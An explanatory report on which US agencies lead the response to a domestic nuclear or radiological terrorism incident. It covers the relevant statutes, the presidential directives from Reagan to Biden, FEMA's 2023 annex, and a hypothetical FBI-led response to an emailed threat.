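# Who Is in Charge of a Domestic Nuclear Terrorism Incident in the United States

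## What counts as a domestic nuclear terrorism incident, and who responds

A domestic nuclear terrorism incident is a threat or attack inside the United States in which someone uses, or claims to have, a nuclear device or radioactive material. No single agency is in charge of the whole response. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) leads the effort to find and stop the people responsible. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) coordinates federal help for the people in danger. Energy Department scientists support both agencies, and the armed forces can assist on request. Governors and mayors keep their ordinary powers over public safety.

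FEMA's *Nuclear/Radiological Incident Annex to the Response and Recovery Federal Interagency Operational Plan* (2023) is the fullest public account of how these pieces fit together. It is the federal plan for all nuclear and radiological incidents short of war, and terrorism is a small part of what it covers. Most such incidents start when someone loses, steals or mishandles a fairly weak radioactive source, and local authorities manage most of them. Even slight suspicion of terrorism is enough to change how an incident is classified, because federal policy is to treat any possible terrorist incident as a real one until the Attorney General, acting through the FBI Director, determines otherwise.

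### The kinds of incident

An incident can begin with a threat alone. Under federal law, a threat involving nuclear or radiological material is a crime even if the person making it has no such material. The FBI can therefore investigate from the first phone call or email, and can continue if the threat turns out to be a hoax.

When a device is suspected, responders may have an actual object to find and deal with. FEMA's definition of a nuclear device includes one that only appears, or is only claimed, to be capable of a harmful nuclear reaction. Unless they have evidence to the contrary, responders assume that the device is credible, that whoever holds it intends to defend and use it, and that it will work.

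The same definition covers any American nuclear weapon that has left its custodian's control. With a stolen weapon, unlike an improvised one, the government knows what it is looking for because it built the weapon. The Energy Department has teams that can help recover it.

A radiological dispersal device spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Most people call it a dirty bomb when it uses conventional explosives. A radiological exposure device is a hidden radioactive source that irradiates people nearby without their knowledge. Its victims may not fall ill for days or weeks, so doctors may be the first to notice the attack.

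The last kind of incident is a nuclear detonation. Even a relatively small one in a city could kill tens of thousands of people and contaminate hundreds of square miles. Most dispersal devices, by contrast, would not release enough radiation to kill anyone. They would do harm mainly through contamination, cleanup costs and making places unusable for years.

One case can pass through several of these stages. A threat can lead to a search, and the search can lead to a suspected device. FEMA's planners presume that another attack may follow an intentional incident, so agencies would be looking for a second device, and competing for scarce specialists and equipment, while still treating casualties from the first.

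### The agencies

The FBI is part of the Justice Department. The Attorney General, acting through the FBI Director, leads investigations of terrorism inside the United States and has primary responsibility for finding a weapon of mass destruction there and rendering it safe, which means making it unable to function. Every FBI field office has bomb technicians and a coordinator for such weapons, and the FBI sets up the command posts where other agencies join it.

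The Energy Department provides nuclear expertise through its Nuclear Emergency Support Team (NEST). The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that looks after the country's nuclear weapons stockpile, runs the team. NEST includes all of the department's nuclear and radiological emergency responders. They help counter threats from weapons, respond to accidents involving American nuclear weapons, measure contamination, and work out where nuclear material came from.

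The Defense Department is responsible for incidents involving nuclear weapons in its custody. It also has military units with skills that civilian agencies lack, but those units need the approval of the Secretary of Defense before they can help. In September 2025, President Trump authorized "Department of War" as a secondary title for the department, which does not change who may do what in a nuclear incident. Under his order, the White House's *Restoring the United States Department of War* (2025), the old name still governs wherever it appears in statute. The House has since passed a bill that would make the new name official, according to the Associated Press' *House votes for Department of War renaming* (2026). In late October 2026 the title still rested on the order alone, as EconoTimes' *Sean Parnell Urges Congress to Put ‘Department of War’ Name Into Law* noted.

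The Secretary of Homeland Security is the principal federal official for managing domestic incidents and is responsible for coordinating resources across departments. FEMA, an agency within the Department of Homeland Security, does much of this coordination. It coordinates government-wide relief once the President declares a disaster or emergency under the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster law.

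The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) deals with contamination and takes over long-term radiation monitoring from the Energy Department as the emergency eases. The Federal On-Scene Coordinator, who directs the federal response to a hazardous release, usually comes from the EPA in inland areas and from the Coast Guard on the coast. This title is easy to confuse with that of the FBI on-scene commander, who runs the law-enforcement response at the site. The United States Government's *Interagency Domestic Terrorism Concept of Operations Plan* (2001), an agreement among six departments and agencies, used "Federal OSC" for the FBI official, while FEMA's 2023 annex uses it for the coordinator.

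The first responders to arrive will work for state and local governments. A senior local fire or police official will probably take control of the scene before any federal team arrives. During a declared emergency, the governor controls the state's emergency services. State and local governments normally decide whether residents should evacuate or stay indoors, and federal agencies give them recommendations and technical advice.

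White House staff bring the President's authority but few people and little equipment. Under the 2001 plan, the FBI Director had to seek authorization through groups of the National Security Council, the President's forum for security policy, before sending an interagency team of advisers to the scene. Under the 2023 annex, the White House communications office approves the content of the federal strategy for informing the public and gives it direction during an incident.

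### Leading, commanding and coordinating

For years federal planners divided the work into crisis management and consequence management. Crisis management meant anticipating, preventing and resolving a terrorist threat, including surveillance, negotiation, searching for a device and rendering it safe. Consequence management meant protecting public health, restoring essential services and giving relief to the people, businesses and governments affected by an attack. Under the 2001 plan, the FBI led crisis management and FEMA led consequence management.

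Federal law gave the federal government primary authority to prevent and respond to terrorism (crisis management), and state and local governments primary authority to respond to the consequences (consequence management), with federal agencies assisting. The signatories expected both to go on at once, with crisis management generally taking priority until a weapon went off and consequence management afterwards. Newer plans mostly use the terms "prevention mission" and "law enforcement response" instead of "crisis management", but the division of labor is recognizably the same.

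The meaning of "lead" has changed a little more. In 2001 the FBI and FEMA were each a "lead agency" for one function, and a single "lead federal agency" was in charge of the overall response. The FBI held that role until the Attorney General transferred it to FEMA. In the 2023 annex, FEMA describes the lead federal agency as responsible for leading and coordinating all aspects of the federal response. It also allows for more than one such agency in an incident, because each leads within its own authority. The drafting is awkward, since two agencies cannot both lead all of the same response. The workable reading is that each agency leads part of the response, so the question of which agency is leading may have two correct answers.

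Leading is also different from commanding. FEMA defines command as "directing or ordering by virtue of explicit statutory, regulatory, or delegated authority." To coordinate is "to advance an analysis and exchange of information systematically among principals" so that they can carry out their responsibilities in the incident. A coordinator can make sure that everyone has the same facts and has heard the same proposal but, unlike a commander, can't order them to follow it.

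Suppose the FBI has good reason to think there is a nuclear device in a warehouse on the edge of a city. The FBI on-scene commander leads the law-enforcement response and can order FBI agents to watch the building. She would also like a military unit to stand by, but she cannot order one to come. Under the procedure in the 2001 plan, the Attorney General would send a request to the Secretary of Defense, and if the Secretary approved it, the order would reach the unit through military channels. The commander would prefer that the city not evacuate the surrounding blocks yet, because the people in the warehouse would notice. The mayor does not work for her either, so she can only explain the risk and ask the city to wait.

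Federal specialists working with the FBI at the scene may answer to another agency. Under the United States Government's 2001 plan, agencies generally kept operational control of the people and equipment they supplied. Exceptions that give the FBI control of other agencies' staff have had to be in writing. For example, the 2023 annex gives the FBI operational control of the Domestic Emergency Support Team (DEST), a rapidly deployable group of advisers from several agencies, for as long as the team is active.

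Planners call for unity of effort, meaning that agencies work toward common objectives while each keeps its own chain of command. This is weaker than unity of command, in which everyone answers to one superior. FEMA argues for unity of effort because agencies that act independently in such a complicated response may cause unintended harm. But agreeing on an objective does not establish who makes the final decision when two agencies interpret it differently.

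### What the structure has to cope with

The warehouse case is hard because several things have to happen in the same few hours, and some interfere with others.

Investigators want secrecy because they do not know who else is involved or whether there is a second device, and publicity could prompt whoever has the device to move or act. FEMA accepts that in rare cases security concerns may limit what information officials can release. Even moving relief supplies closer to the city ahead of time could give the operation away, so the annex calls for coordinating any such move closely with law enforcement.

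The site is a federal crime scene, and the evidence agents recover there may identify the attackers or their next target. If the device has gone off, the site is also a disaster area where people need rescuing. Survivors may be witnesses, and investigators need responders to preserve human remains as evidence. Saving life comes first under the plan, but firefighters clearing debris to reach the injured will disturb evidence that investigators want left in place.

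Technical specialists have to deal with the device, and they may have to do this delicate work near people prepared to defend it with weapons. In that case, armed responders are needed at the same place and time. If radioactive material has escaped, response teams should not enter an affected area until someone can measure the radiation there reliably, which may delay police and medics as well as scientists.

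Most people know little about radiation, so clear early instructions can limit their exposure and save lives. Early communication also matters because FEMA's planners expect frightened people to flee uncontaminated areas and block the roads, and others to crowd hospitals without needing treatment. But federal agencies must coordinate with the Attorney General before releasing information about a possible terrorist incident, to avoid revealing something investigators need to protect.

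American law divides these tasks among several authorities, so no single agency can make all the trade-offs between them. The Attorney General and the FBI are responsible for the investigation, military help depends on the Secretary of Defense, federal disaster relief runs through FEMA, and evacuation is usually a state or local decision. In 2001, US government planners assumed that no single agency at any level had both the authority and the expertise to act alone, particularly where nuclear or radiological materials were involved. They also foresaw that local, state and federal responders might each draw their own perimeter around the same site, creating overlapping perimeters controlled by different authorities.

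The 2001 plan ranked eight priorities for responders. Preserving life came first, preventing the threatened act second, and dealing with an unused weapon third. Informing the public was fifth. Catching and prosecuting the perpetrators was seventh, even though the plan put a law-enforcement agency in the lead.

A ranking like this settles some arguments, such as whether to hold back an ambulance to protect a footprint, but not the one about the warehouse, where both sides are trying to preserve life. The mayor wants to empty the neighborhood now, the FBI commander thinks a quiet approach gives the best chance of stopping the device altogether, and neither can be sure who is right. The plan required the FBI on-scene commander and the senior FEMA official to resolve disputes between crisis and consequence management over scarce federal resources immediately or get an answer from higher up. That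 procedure could decide where a federal team went, but it gave neither official the mayor's power to order or refuse an evacuation.

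## The laws and presidential directives that assign the lead

The FBI commander's authority comes from federal criminal law, so she can't overrule the mayor. Congress has made certain acts federal crimes and told the Attorney General to investigate them. Presidents have used directives to divide the rest of the federal work among departments. Because a directive is an order to the executive branch, a president can use one to make the Energy Department support the FBI, but not to create a crime or put a mayor under a federal official's command. Interagency plans rank below directives. FEMA notes in the 2023 annex that the plan neither creates nor changes any authorities. An agency may take emergency action on its own within the limits of its statutes.

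Administrations have used different names for the same kind of presidential directive. It was an NSDD under Reagan, a PDD under Clinton, an HSPD under George W. Bush, a PPD under Obama, an NSPM in Trump's first term and an NSM under Biden.

### The crimes and who investigates them

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 regulates nuclear material and bans private possession of atomic weapons. It also directs the FBI to investigate all alleged or suspected criminal violations of the Act, whereas most federal criminal laws leave the choice of investigator to other provisions.

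A Justice Department regulation, 28 CFR 0.85, makes the FBI the lead agency for investigating terrorism crimes within its jurisdiction, including preparations for them. In it, the department also asks other federal agencies to notify the FBI promptly when they identify someone engaged in terrorism. The Attorney General can amend this regulation without an act of Congress, unlike the Atomic Energy Act.

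A broader provision, 18 USC 2332b(f), gives the Attorney General primary investigative responsibility for all "federal crimes of terrorism". To qualify, an act must violate one of a long list of statutes, which includes the nuclear offenses described below, and the offender must have meant to influence or affect the government's conduct by intimidation or coercion, or to retaliate against it.

18 USC 831, *Prohibited transactions involving nuclear materials*, covers threats most fully. Congress passed it in 1982 to carry out a treaty on protecting nuclear material. The section makes it a crime to obtain such material by theft, fraud, force or intimidation, or to carry it into or out of a country without lawful authority. It also prohibits handling the material without authority in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, death, serious injury or substantial damage. The section covers attempts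 and conspiracies too.

Two provisions of section 831 deal with threats alone. The first makes it a crime to try to compel anyone, including a government, to act or refrain from acting by threatening to steal nuclear material or smuggle it across a border. The second covers threats to use the material to kill or seriously injure people or substantially damage property or the environment, if the circumstances make it reasonable to take the threat seriously. The second provision is the one that fits ordinary nuclear blackmail, and it requires neither a demand nor any actual material. A threat that leads to no deaths carries up to 20 years in prison. Both provisions apply to "whoever" commits the offense, a word that is difficult to apply when a software system makes the threat.

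At first the section covered only nuclear material such as plutonium and enriched uranium. In 1996 Congress extended it to byproduct material, which contains radioactive isotopes made in a reactor or accelerator. Congress had found that federal criminal statutes did not protect adequately against radioactive material that was hazardous but not weapons-grade, and it mentioned dispersal devices as one of the dangers. In 2015 it added smuggling to the offenses.

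The United States has jurisdiction over an offense under section 831 if any one of seven conditions is met. For example, the offense may be committed inside the country, the threat may be directed at the United States from anywhere in the world, or the offender or victim may be American. A foreigner who acted wholly abroad can be charged if he is later found in the United States. The section also contains an exception to the usual limits on using soldiers to enforce civilian law.

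Three more statutes overlap with this one:

- **18 USC 2332a** covers using a weapon of mass destruction, as well as threatening, attempting or conspiring to use one. The definition includes any weapon designed to release radiation at a level dangerous to human life. If the target is a private person or private property inside the United States, prosecutors need a link to interstate or foreign commerce, such as use of the mail. They need no such link if the target is federal property.
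- **18 USC 2332h** is aimed at radiological devices, and covers making, acquiring, transferring, possessing or using one. It reaches a threat only if the person making it also possesses the device. The minimum sentence is 25 years, which is longer than the maximum for a threat under section 831 that leads to no deaths. Jurisdiction can rest on an effect on commerce, an American offender or victim abroad, or federal property as the target.
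- **18 USC 2332i**, which dates from 2015, covers possessing radioactive material or a device with intent to cause death, serious injury or substantial damage. It also covers using either one, sabotaging a nuclear facility so as to release radioactive material, and making credible threats to do these things. Conduct inside the United States is enough for jurisdiction.

Suppose a man emails a bank, falsely claiming that he has hidden a radioactive source in its lobby and demanding a million dollars to reveal where it is. Section 2332h does not apply because he has no source, but section 831 does if the bank could reasonably take him seriously. He may not have committed a "federal crime of terrorism", since he wanted a company's money and was not trying to influence the government. The FBI would still investigate, because it has general authority over federal crimes that Congress has not given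 exclusively to another agency. It can open the case without first establishing his motive.

These statutes give the FBI a firm claim to the investigation, but Presidents have had to decide separately who manages everything else that federal agencies do at the scene.

### From a lead agency to a division of labor

In January 1986, after a review by the Vice President's task force on terrorism, President Reagan issued NSDD-207, which gave the lead in a terrorist incident to the agency with the most direct operational role. The directive was Top Secret, but the CIA released the text in 2012 as the White House's *Transmittal of National Decision Directive (NSDD) 207* (1986). The lead normally depended on where the incident took place. The State Department led abroad and the Justice Department led inside the United States, with the FBI in charge of the operational response unless the Attorney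 General specified otherwise. The Federal Aviation Administration led on aircraft hijackings. If it was unclear who should lead, the President's national security adviser would decide.

The lead agency coordinated every operational aspect of the incident, including intelligence and dealings with the press. Reagan's directive dealt with hostages, hijackers and bombers, and did not name an agency to lead relief for the victims of a large attack. FEMA's only assignment was to study how vulnerable power grids, computerized banking and similar systems were to terrorism.

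President Clinton's PDD-39 filled this gap in June 1995, two months after the Oklahoma City bombing. For years, most people knew its domestic assignments only through official abstracts. In the redacted release, the list of lead agencies ends after the State Department's role abroad, omitting the paragraphs on the Justice Department and the FBI. The Clinton Library holds the directive, and a fuller declassified copy, the White House's *U.S. Policy on Counterterrorism* (1995), includes those paragraphs.

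The fuller text confirms that Clinton kept the Justice Department as the domestic lead agency and made the FBI the on-scene manager for the whole US government. FEMA had to ensure that the federal disaster plan could handle terrorism against large populations, including attacks with weapons of mass destruction. During an incident, FEMA would support the Justice Department in Washington and at the scene until the Attorney General transferred the lead to FEMA. If casualties and damage were very large, the President might appoint a personal representative to represent federal authority during the recovery.

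PDD-39 also had a section on weapons of mass destruction. It told the Defense Department and the FBI to keep plans for quickly removing or destroying such weapons in terrorists' hands when ordered, and told the Energy Department to provide technical expertise. The agencies' guidelines on who could authorize the recovery or disabling of a weapon had to be consistent with one another.

The FBI was protective of its lead role. In a memo that accompanied the directive, national security adviser Anthony Lake told Clinton about a dispute over the White House group that coordinated counterterrorism policy. The Treasury wanted a permanent seat, but FBI Director Louis Freeh objected, partly because he thought this would confuse responsibility for domestic incidents. The FBI also wanted to remove any mention of the group's coordinating role in domestic incidents. It gave way after the drafters made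 clear that the group, which could review the FBI's work, could not make decisions, direct agencies or get involved in criminal investigations.

### Why the handover looked like a sequence

PDD-39 has a heading for consequence management but does not use the phrase "crisis management". The two terms appear together in FEMA's *Terrorism Incident Annex to the Federal Response Plan* (1997), which explained how agencies would carry out the directive. The annex said that the two kinds of work might happen at the same time, that they would start together in an attack without warning, and that FEMA would remain responsible for consequence management throughout.

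Yet much of the procedure was written as a series of stages. Before an attack, relief agencies would send representatives to the FBI's operations center to monitor events and advise. If an attack became imminent or took place, and the President ordered a relief operation, the representatives would begin to leave the center and work through FEMA's structures. The FBI's policy was to involve only the agencies it asked for in crisis management, so FEMA's knowledge of a threat and its chance to prepare depended heavily on when the FBI chose to bring it in.

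Clinton's second directive, PDD-62 of May 1998, made the handover more explicit. Under the White House's *Protection Against Unconventional Threats to the Homeland and Americans Overseas* (1998), the FBI would lead the operational response to an incident involving a weapon of mass destruction, and FEMA would deal with the consequences. The Attorney General could transfer the lead to FEMA after determining, on the FBI Director's advice and in coordination with FEMA's Director, that the incident or threat had subsided.

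The public summary differed slightly from the directive. The White House's *Combating Terrorism* (1998), which included an unclassified abstract, listed both the FBI and FEMA as lead federal agencies, the FBI for crisis management and FEMA for consequence management. The directive's general provision assigned a single lead-agency responsibility, which passed from the FBI to FEMA. State officials reading the abstract could reasonably have thought that FEMA already led its half of the response, while federal officials with the full text could have thought that FEMA was still waiting for the lead. The full text stayed classified until a government appeals panel released it in March 2014, as the Federation of American Scientists reported. A few passages are still blacked out.

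Critics objected that this arrangement implied that the FBI would deal with the crisis first and FEMA would deal with the consequences afterward. An attack could require both at once. For example, a bomb might scatter radioactive material in a business district without warning, and the FBI might believe the bombers have another. Within hours, thousands of people would need treatment, shelter and advice, so relief would be the largest federal task. But the threat would not have subsided, so under the 1998 test the FBI should keep the overall lead. If the Attorney General transferred it anyway, FEMA would take over the lead during the search for a second bomb.

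The 1997 annex avoided the worst of this problem by letting FEMA run a relief operation before any transfer of the lead from the FBI. That made the transfer harder to understand. FEMA could already be leading its own work, and the FBI would keep leading the investigation afterwards, so the transfer mainly gave FEMA the final say when the two conflicted. The planned sequence was therefore less rigid than some criticism suggests, but it still put one agency in a supporting role when both had urgent work.

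In January 2001 the Clinton administration published CONPLAN, an interagency plan. The Departments of Justice, Defense, Energy, and Health and Human Services had agreed to it, as had the EPA and FEMA. The plan turned the assignments in the two directives into an unclassified agreement, with procedures that state and local officials could read. It kept the transfer of the lead from the FBI to FEMA.

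### What replaced it after 2003

President George W. Bush's HSPD-5, issued in February 2003, replaced the two-stage model with a policy of treating crisis management and consequence management as a single function. Bush gave the job of coordinating federal operations to the Secretary of the new Department of Homeland Security, who would coordinate the federal resources used in a response if any one of four conditions was met: another federal agency asked for help, overwhelmed state and local authorities asked for help, more than one federal agency became substantially involved, or the President told the Secretary to take over. A serious nuclear incident would probably meet several of these conditions within hours.

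HSPD-5 left the Attorney General in charge of criminal investigations of terrorist acts and threats, and of related intelligence collection inside the United States. The Attorney General would also coordinate law-enforcement efforts to prevent and disrupt attacks, generally through the FBI. The Secretary of Homeland Security did not gain command of the FBI, and the Secretary of Defense kept command of military forces. Bush's directive told the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security to work out how their departments would cooperate, which left the boundary between them to later agreements.

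Under HSPD-5, the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security would each lead from the start, without waiting for the other to transfer authority. The directive did not create a single commander, so if their priorities conflicted, they would have to agree or take the matter to the President.

The National Response Plan of December 2004 put HSPD-5 into practice. It replaced the Federal Response Plan, which FEMA had amended in 1997, as well as CONPLAN and an older plan for radiological emergencies. It also used a field representative for the Secretary, the Principal Federal Official, whose relationship with the other leaders on the scene later caused problems. The National Response Framework replaced the plan in 2008. FEMA describes the framework's 2019 edition as a guide to how the country responds to every type of disaster. Detailed federal arrangements are in separate operational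 plans and their annexes. The annex of May 2023 replaced a 2016 version and a 2009 plan for improvised nuclear devices.

President Obama's PPD-44 of November 2016 provided for the government to identify a lead federal agency promptly when an incident needed one, and to have a suitable team available to manage it. This matters most when an incident does not obviously belong to any department. The nuclear annex described agencies as having "primary authority" until 2023, when its drafters changed the term to "lead federal agency" to match other national plans. That term was also used in the 1990s, but the change does not bring back the rule that one agency must hand the lead to the next.

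The latest directives specifically on terrorism are NSPM-36 and NSM-19. NSPM-36, issued in January 2021 at the end of President Trump's first term, sets guidelines for how federal agencies respond together to terrorist threats and incidents in the United States and overseas. NSM-19, which President Biden signed in March 2023, covers countering terrorism involving weapons of mass destruction and securing nuclear and radioactive material. Both directives are classified, but the unclassified annex lists them among its authorities and shows some of the resulting assignments.

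### Who leads under the 2023 annex

For accidents, the lead usually depends on who owns, licenses or has custody of the facility or material. Table 1 of FEMA's annex sets this out in detail. In somewhat simplified form, it reads:

| Incident | Lead federal agency for the response |
| --- | --- |
| Nuclear facility that the Defense or Energy Department owns or operates | The department concerned |
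| Nuclear facility with a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or a state that licenses on its behalf | NRC |
| Other nuclear facilities, including those whose owners can't pay or respond | EPA |
| Nuclear weapon or component in Defense or Energy Department custody | The department with custody |
| Radioactive material that the Defense or Energy Department owns or ships | The department concerned |
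| Other licensed radioactive material | NRC |
| Unlicensed material with no federal owner | Coast Guard in coastal areas, EPA elsewhere |
| Radioactive material in a spacecraft that comes down in the United States | NASA or the Defense Department if it manages the craft; usually the Coast Guard or EPA for others |
| Radioactive material imported by mistake and stopped at the border | Customs and Border Protection |
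| Contaminated consumer goods that reach the market before anyone notices | EPA |
| Accidental incidents with lost, found or abandoned material | Energy Department, through NNSA |
| Help to foreign governments | State Department |
| All intentional incidents involving nuclear or radiological facilities or materials | Department of Homeland Security, through FEMA |

The arrangement makes sense for accidents because an agency that owns a facility knows what is inside it, and an agency that licenses one has the records and already has authority over the operator. If a truck carrying a licensed radioactive source overturns on a highway, the NRC leads the federal response, but the Energy Department leads if it owned the source.

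Suppose someone steals the source from the truck and puts it in a dispersal device. The incident is now intentional, so the last row applies and FEMA leads. Ownership is a poor guide here because the main tasks are likely to be sheltering, treating and informing large numbers of people, which the former owner has no special ability to do. Attackers could also mix materials from several owners, or use material whose origin remains unknown for weeks.

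Table 1 does not list the FBI because it covers only the federal response to an incident's effects. Elsewhere in the annex, the Attorney General, acting through the FBI Director, leads the law-enforcement response and the criminal investigation. The Attorney General also has the primary responsibility, described earlier, for finding a weapon and rendering it safe. This may be most of the work when there is a threat but nothing has gone off. An intentional incident therefore has at least two federal leaders, with FEMA responsible for the effects and the FBI for law enforcement and the weapon.

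If attackers damaged a commercial nuclear power plant and released radiation into a nearby town, FEMA would lead the wider response because the incident was intentional. But under a footnote to the table's introduction, the NRC remains the primary federal authority for the response on the site of a plant it licenses, even if FEMA coordinates the rest. The FBI would also be investigating inside the plant. Each agency would have a sound claim to its part, but the NRC and the FBI might both have a claim to the control room.

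Table 1 does not clearly assign the lead for a stolen American nuclear weapon. It gives the lead to the Defense Department or the Energy Department when the weapon is in that department's custody, but theft ends that custody. The last row seems to fit better because theft is intentional, and the FBI would then lead the search under its own authority. The department that lost the weapon would still know the most about it. The annex may be easier to follow in practice than this suggests, because an agency can contribute its experts without having the lead.

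If a lead agency other than the FBI suspects a crime, it should immediately tell the nearest FBI field office. Agencies carrying out the response must cooperate with the investigation while giving priority to saving lives. If a state asks the wrong federal agency for help, that agency must notify the right one. A note to the table allows FEMA to lead or support the management of consequences for another lead agency in a complex incident, so an accident that starts under the NRC or the EPA need not stay entirely with that agency.

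### The presumption of terrorism

All this depends on knowing whether an incident was intentional, and in the first hours nobody may know. Federal policy is therefore to treat a possible terrorist incident as a real one until the Attorney General determines otherwise.

The presumption puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to rule out terrorism. If the FBI had to confirm terrorism before taking the lead, evidence might disappear and accomplices might escape during the delay. Treating an accident as an attack also has drawbacks, since agents may restrict access to the site and officials may withhold information that the public would normally receive. The reason for presuming terrorism despite these drawbacks is that a missed attack could lead to a second one.

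The FBI still assesses threats, but federal agencies no longer wait for it to confirm terrorism before treating an incident as terrorism, a change of emphasis from the 1990s. Under FEMA's 1997 annex, the FBI would begin a threat assessment when it received a credible threat involving a nuclear, biological or chemical weapon. It would consult agencies with technical expertise about whether the threat was viable, then notify the affected state once it had confirmed a threat or event as terrorism.

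Suppose radiation alarms go off in a train station, with no message, suspect or obvious source. A contractor may have dropped a piece of industrial equipment, or someone may have hidden an exposure device. If terrorism is a real possibility, the FBI leads the law-enforcement response from the outset. It is less clear which agency leads the rest of the response, because Table 1 has no row for an incident with an unknown cause. A presumed terrorist incident would most naturally be grouped with the intentional ones, under FEMA. If the Attorney General later determined that it was an accident, the lead would presumably go back to the agency responsible for that type of material, perhaps the NRC.

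The presumption is a rule for organizing a response, so prosecutors still have to prove every element of a crime. The FBI may stay involved even if investigators rule out terrorism, since a person can commit a nuclear offense for money or revenge. Ruling it out would, however, remove the main reason for treating the incident as part of a possible campaign of attacks.

### What is secret and what is in force

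Most of the older directives are now public, including Reagan's NSDD-207, nearly all of PDD-62 and the fuller version of PDD-39. HSPD-5 was public from the start. FEMA's annex marks NSPM-36 and NSM-19 as classified but cites PPD-44 without that marking.

Some of the detailed guidance below the presidential directives has also been secret. In 1997, FEMA referred readers to classified domestic guidelines under PDD-39 and to two classified FBI contingency plans, one for nuclear incidents and one for chemical and biological incidents. The domestic guidelines explained who would authorize an interagency team of advisers and how it would be organized. Judging by its title, NSPM-36 covers some of the same subjects today. As a result, the public has a good account of which agency leads each part of the response, but a much poorer one of how officials settle disagreements between agencies.

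The criminal statutes remain law until Congress changes them. The directives are easier to replace, because a new President can amend or revoke them, and can do so without announcing it if they are classified. FEMA's annex is therefore good evidence that HSPD-5, PPD-44, NSPM-36 and NSM-19 were in effect in May 2023, but it can't show that they all still are.

In March 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14239 told the national security adviser to review federal preparedness and response policies, including the preparedness directives, and recommend which to revise, rescind or replace. Ordering the review did not revoke any of them, and the President would have to act on a recommendation for it to take effect. Table 1 is therefore best read as the arrangement published in May 2023, subject to any later presidential decision.

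The President could use a directive to change much of the response. For example, he could have a different official coordinate federal agencies, within the limits of the Stafford Act and the Homeland Security Act. He could not use a directive to take primary responsibility for investigating terrorism away from the Attorney General, because Congress assigned it to that office. The Attorney General has more freedom to decide how much of that work to give the FBI, except for crimes under the Atomic Energy Act, whose investigation Congress assigned to the FBI itself.

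## How the FBI runs the response to a nuclear threat

In the first hours of a nuclear threat, one FBI field office does most of the work that the law assigns to the Attorney General. A hypothetical case shows how the response then grows.

An email reaches a governor's office at 6 a.m. on a Tuesday. The sender claims to have hidden a nuclear device in the state's largest port city. He says he will set it off at 6 a.m. on Thursday unless the government frees a particular federal prisoner. He attaches a photograph of a metal case inside a shipping container.

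The hours and details are made up, but the procedures come from FEMA's 2023 annex and, where that is brief, from the United States Government's 2001 plan. The 2001 plan no longer applies, so anything that comes only from it describes past practice, but the FBI still uses most of the same organizational bodies.

### The first calls

The governor's staff call the state police, who call the nearest FBI field office. In 2001, every local, state and federal agency had to notify the FBI of any kind of terrorist threat. FEMA now says that agencies must immediately share information about terrorist threats with an FBI-led Joint Terrorism Task Force, and should also report it to the nearest field office and FBI headquarters.

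These task forces bring together FBI agents, investigators from other federal agencies, and state and local police. A national task force at FBI headquarters coordinates them across the country. In the port city, the task force might already include a detective who knows the docks and a customs officer who can look up a container. Its members start with ordinary police work. They trace the email, find out who writes to the prisoner, and try to identify the place in the photograph.

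The special agent in charge, who heads the field office, opens a command post. The office's weapons of mass destruction (WMD) coordinator becomes the contact for firefighters and public health officials and helps them get federal help. The field office can do this without waiting for Washington because the threat is itself a federal crime.

The governor knew about the threat before the FBI did, but the mayor may still not know about it. Under the 2001 plan, the FBI notified other agencies "as appropriate", and FEMA was supposed to verify that the state and local governments had been told. That check would be useful here because the sender wrote only to the governor.

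### Deciding whether the threat is credible

The FBI decides how much more to do by assessing the email in a Threat Credibility Evaluation, which its WMD Directorate organizes from headquarters with the coordinator in the field office. Other agencies take part because, in FEMA's view, no single agency or level of government can put together a complete picture of a threat. In 2001, the assessors considered whether the sender could have obtained the material, whether he could use it as he described, and how likely he was to carry out the threat. Participants now also discuss how much harm the threat could do and whether the field office needs reinforcements.

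The FBI already leads the law-enforcement response because the incident is presumed to be terrorism, so the evaluation mainly helps determine how many people and teams the government mobilizes. Responders must also treat a suspected device as real, but FEMA does not say whether an emailed claim alone triggers that rule, so the evaluators have some room for judgment.

Suppose by noon they find the sender has accurately described a theft of nuclear material that no government has made public, and they judge the threat credible. On the four-level scale in the 2001 plan, the threat would have moved from Level 3, a potential threat, to Level 2, one step below an actual attack. The FBI would also have sent law-enforcement and counterterrorism agencies an "alert", the warning it used for credible, specific threats. If the sender had not named a city or a date, the FBI would have sent an "advisory"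 instead.

If the evaluators had judged the email not credible, the FBI could still have looked for the person who wrote it, but most of the bodies described below would have stayed inactive.

### The command post in the port city

By mid-afternoon, the field office's command post has grown into a Joint Operations Center (JOC), and the senior FBI official there is the on-scene commander. In 2001, an ordinary FBI command post had three groups, and the FBI added one for consequence management if a case might involve a weapon of mass destruction. FEMA describes much the same four groups today:

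- The Command Group sets priorities, resolves conflicts, and approves the use of investigators and intelligence staff. The on-scene commander leads it. The other members are senior officials who can make decisions for their own federal, state or local agencies, and sometimes people from private companies. In this case, the company that runs the container terminal would probably have a seat. Prosecutors, lawyers and media staff support the group.
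- The Operations Group runs the investigation. It takes in tips and intelligence, and it has specialists in surveillance, negotiation, forensics, hazardous evidence and armed operations.
- The Operations Support Group handles communications, logistics, record-keeping and liaison with other organizations, and looks after victims and witnesses.
- The Consequence Management Group brings in people from FEMA's regional office, the Defense Department, state and local governments, and private companies. They help set joint priorities, so that the commander knows what an FBI operation could mean for the public.

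The 2001 plan called for the Command Group's members to choose strategy together and make operational decisions cooperatively as far as possible, but the FBI kept the authority to make federal crisis-management decisions at all times. Suppose the terminal company wants to stop its cranes so that searchers can work safely, and the commander is afraid that a silent port will alert the sender. She can hold back her own agents, but she has less control over the cranes. To keep them running, she would have to persuade the company or find a legal power that applies.

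The Consequence Management Group may also know less than the investigators. In 2001, FBI and FEMA representatives screened intelligence before the group saw it. Screening protects sources and gets relevant information to planners who might otherwise receive nothing. But if the screeners withhold the location of a pier that agents are watching, for example, the planners may station ambulances on the wrong side of the harbor.

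### The teams at FBI headquarters

In Washington, the FBI manages the crisis from its Strategic Information and Operations Center (SIOC). Under the 2001 plan, headquarters activated the center once it determined that a threat was credible. Other agencies sent liaison officers to the center, which was laid out much like the JOC. The plan's signatories expected that many important decisions at the scene would require consulting higher authorities, and the center gave the field commander one place to call.

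Inside the SIOC, the FBI activates and leads the Weapons of Mass Destruction Strategic Group (WMDSG), an interagency crisis team. The team's membership depends on the threat, so for the port city it would probably include staff from the Energy Department's NNSA. FEMA staffs a unit of the team to advise on protecting the public.

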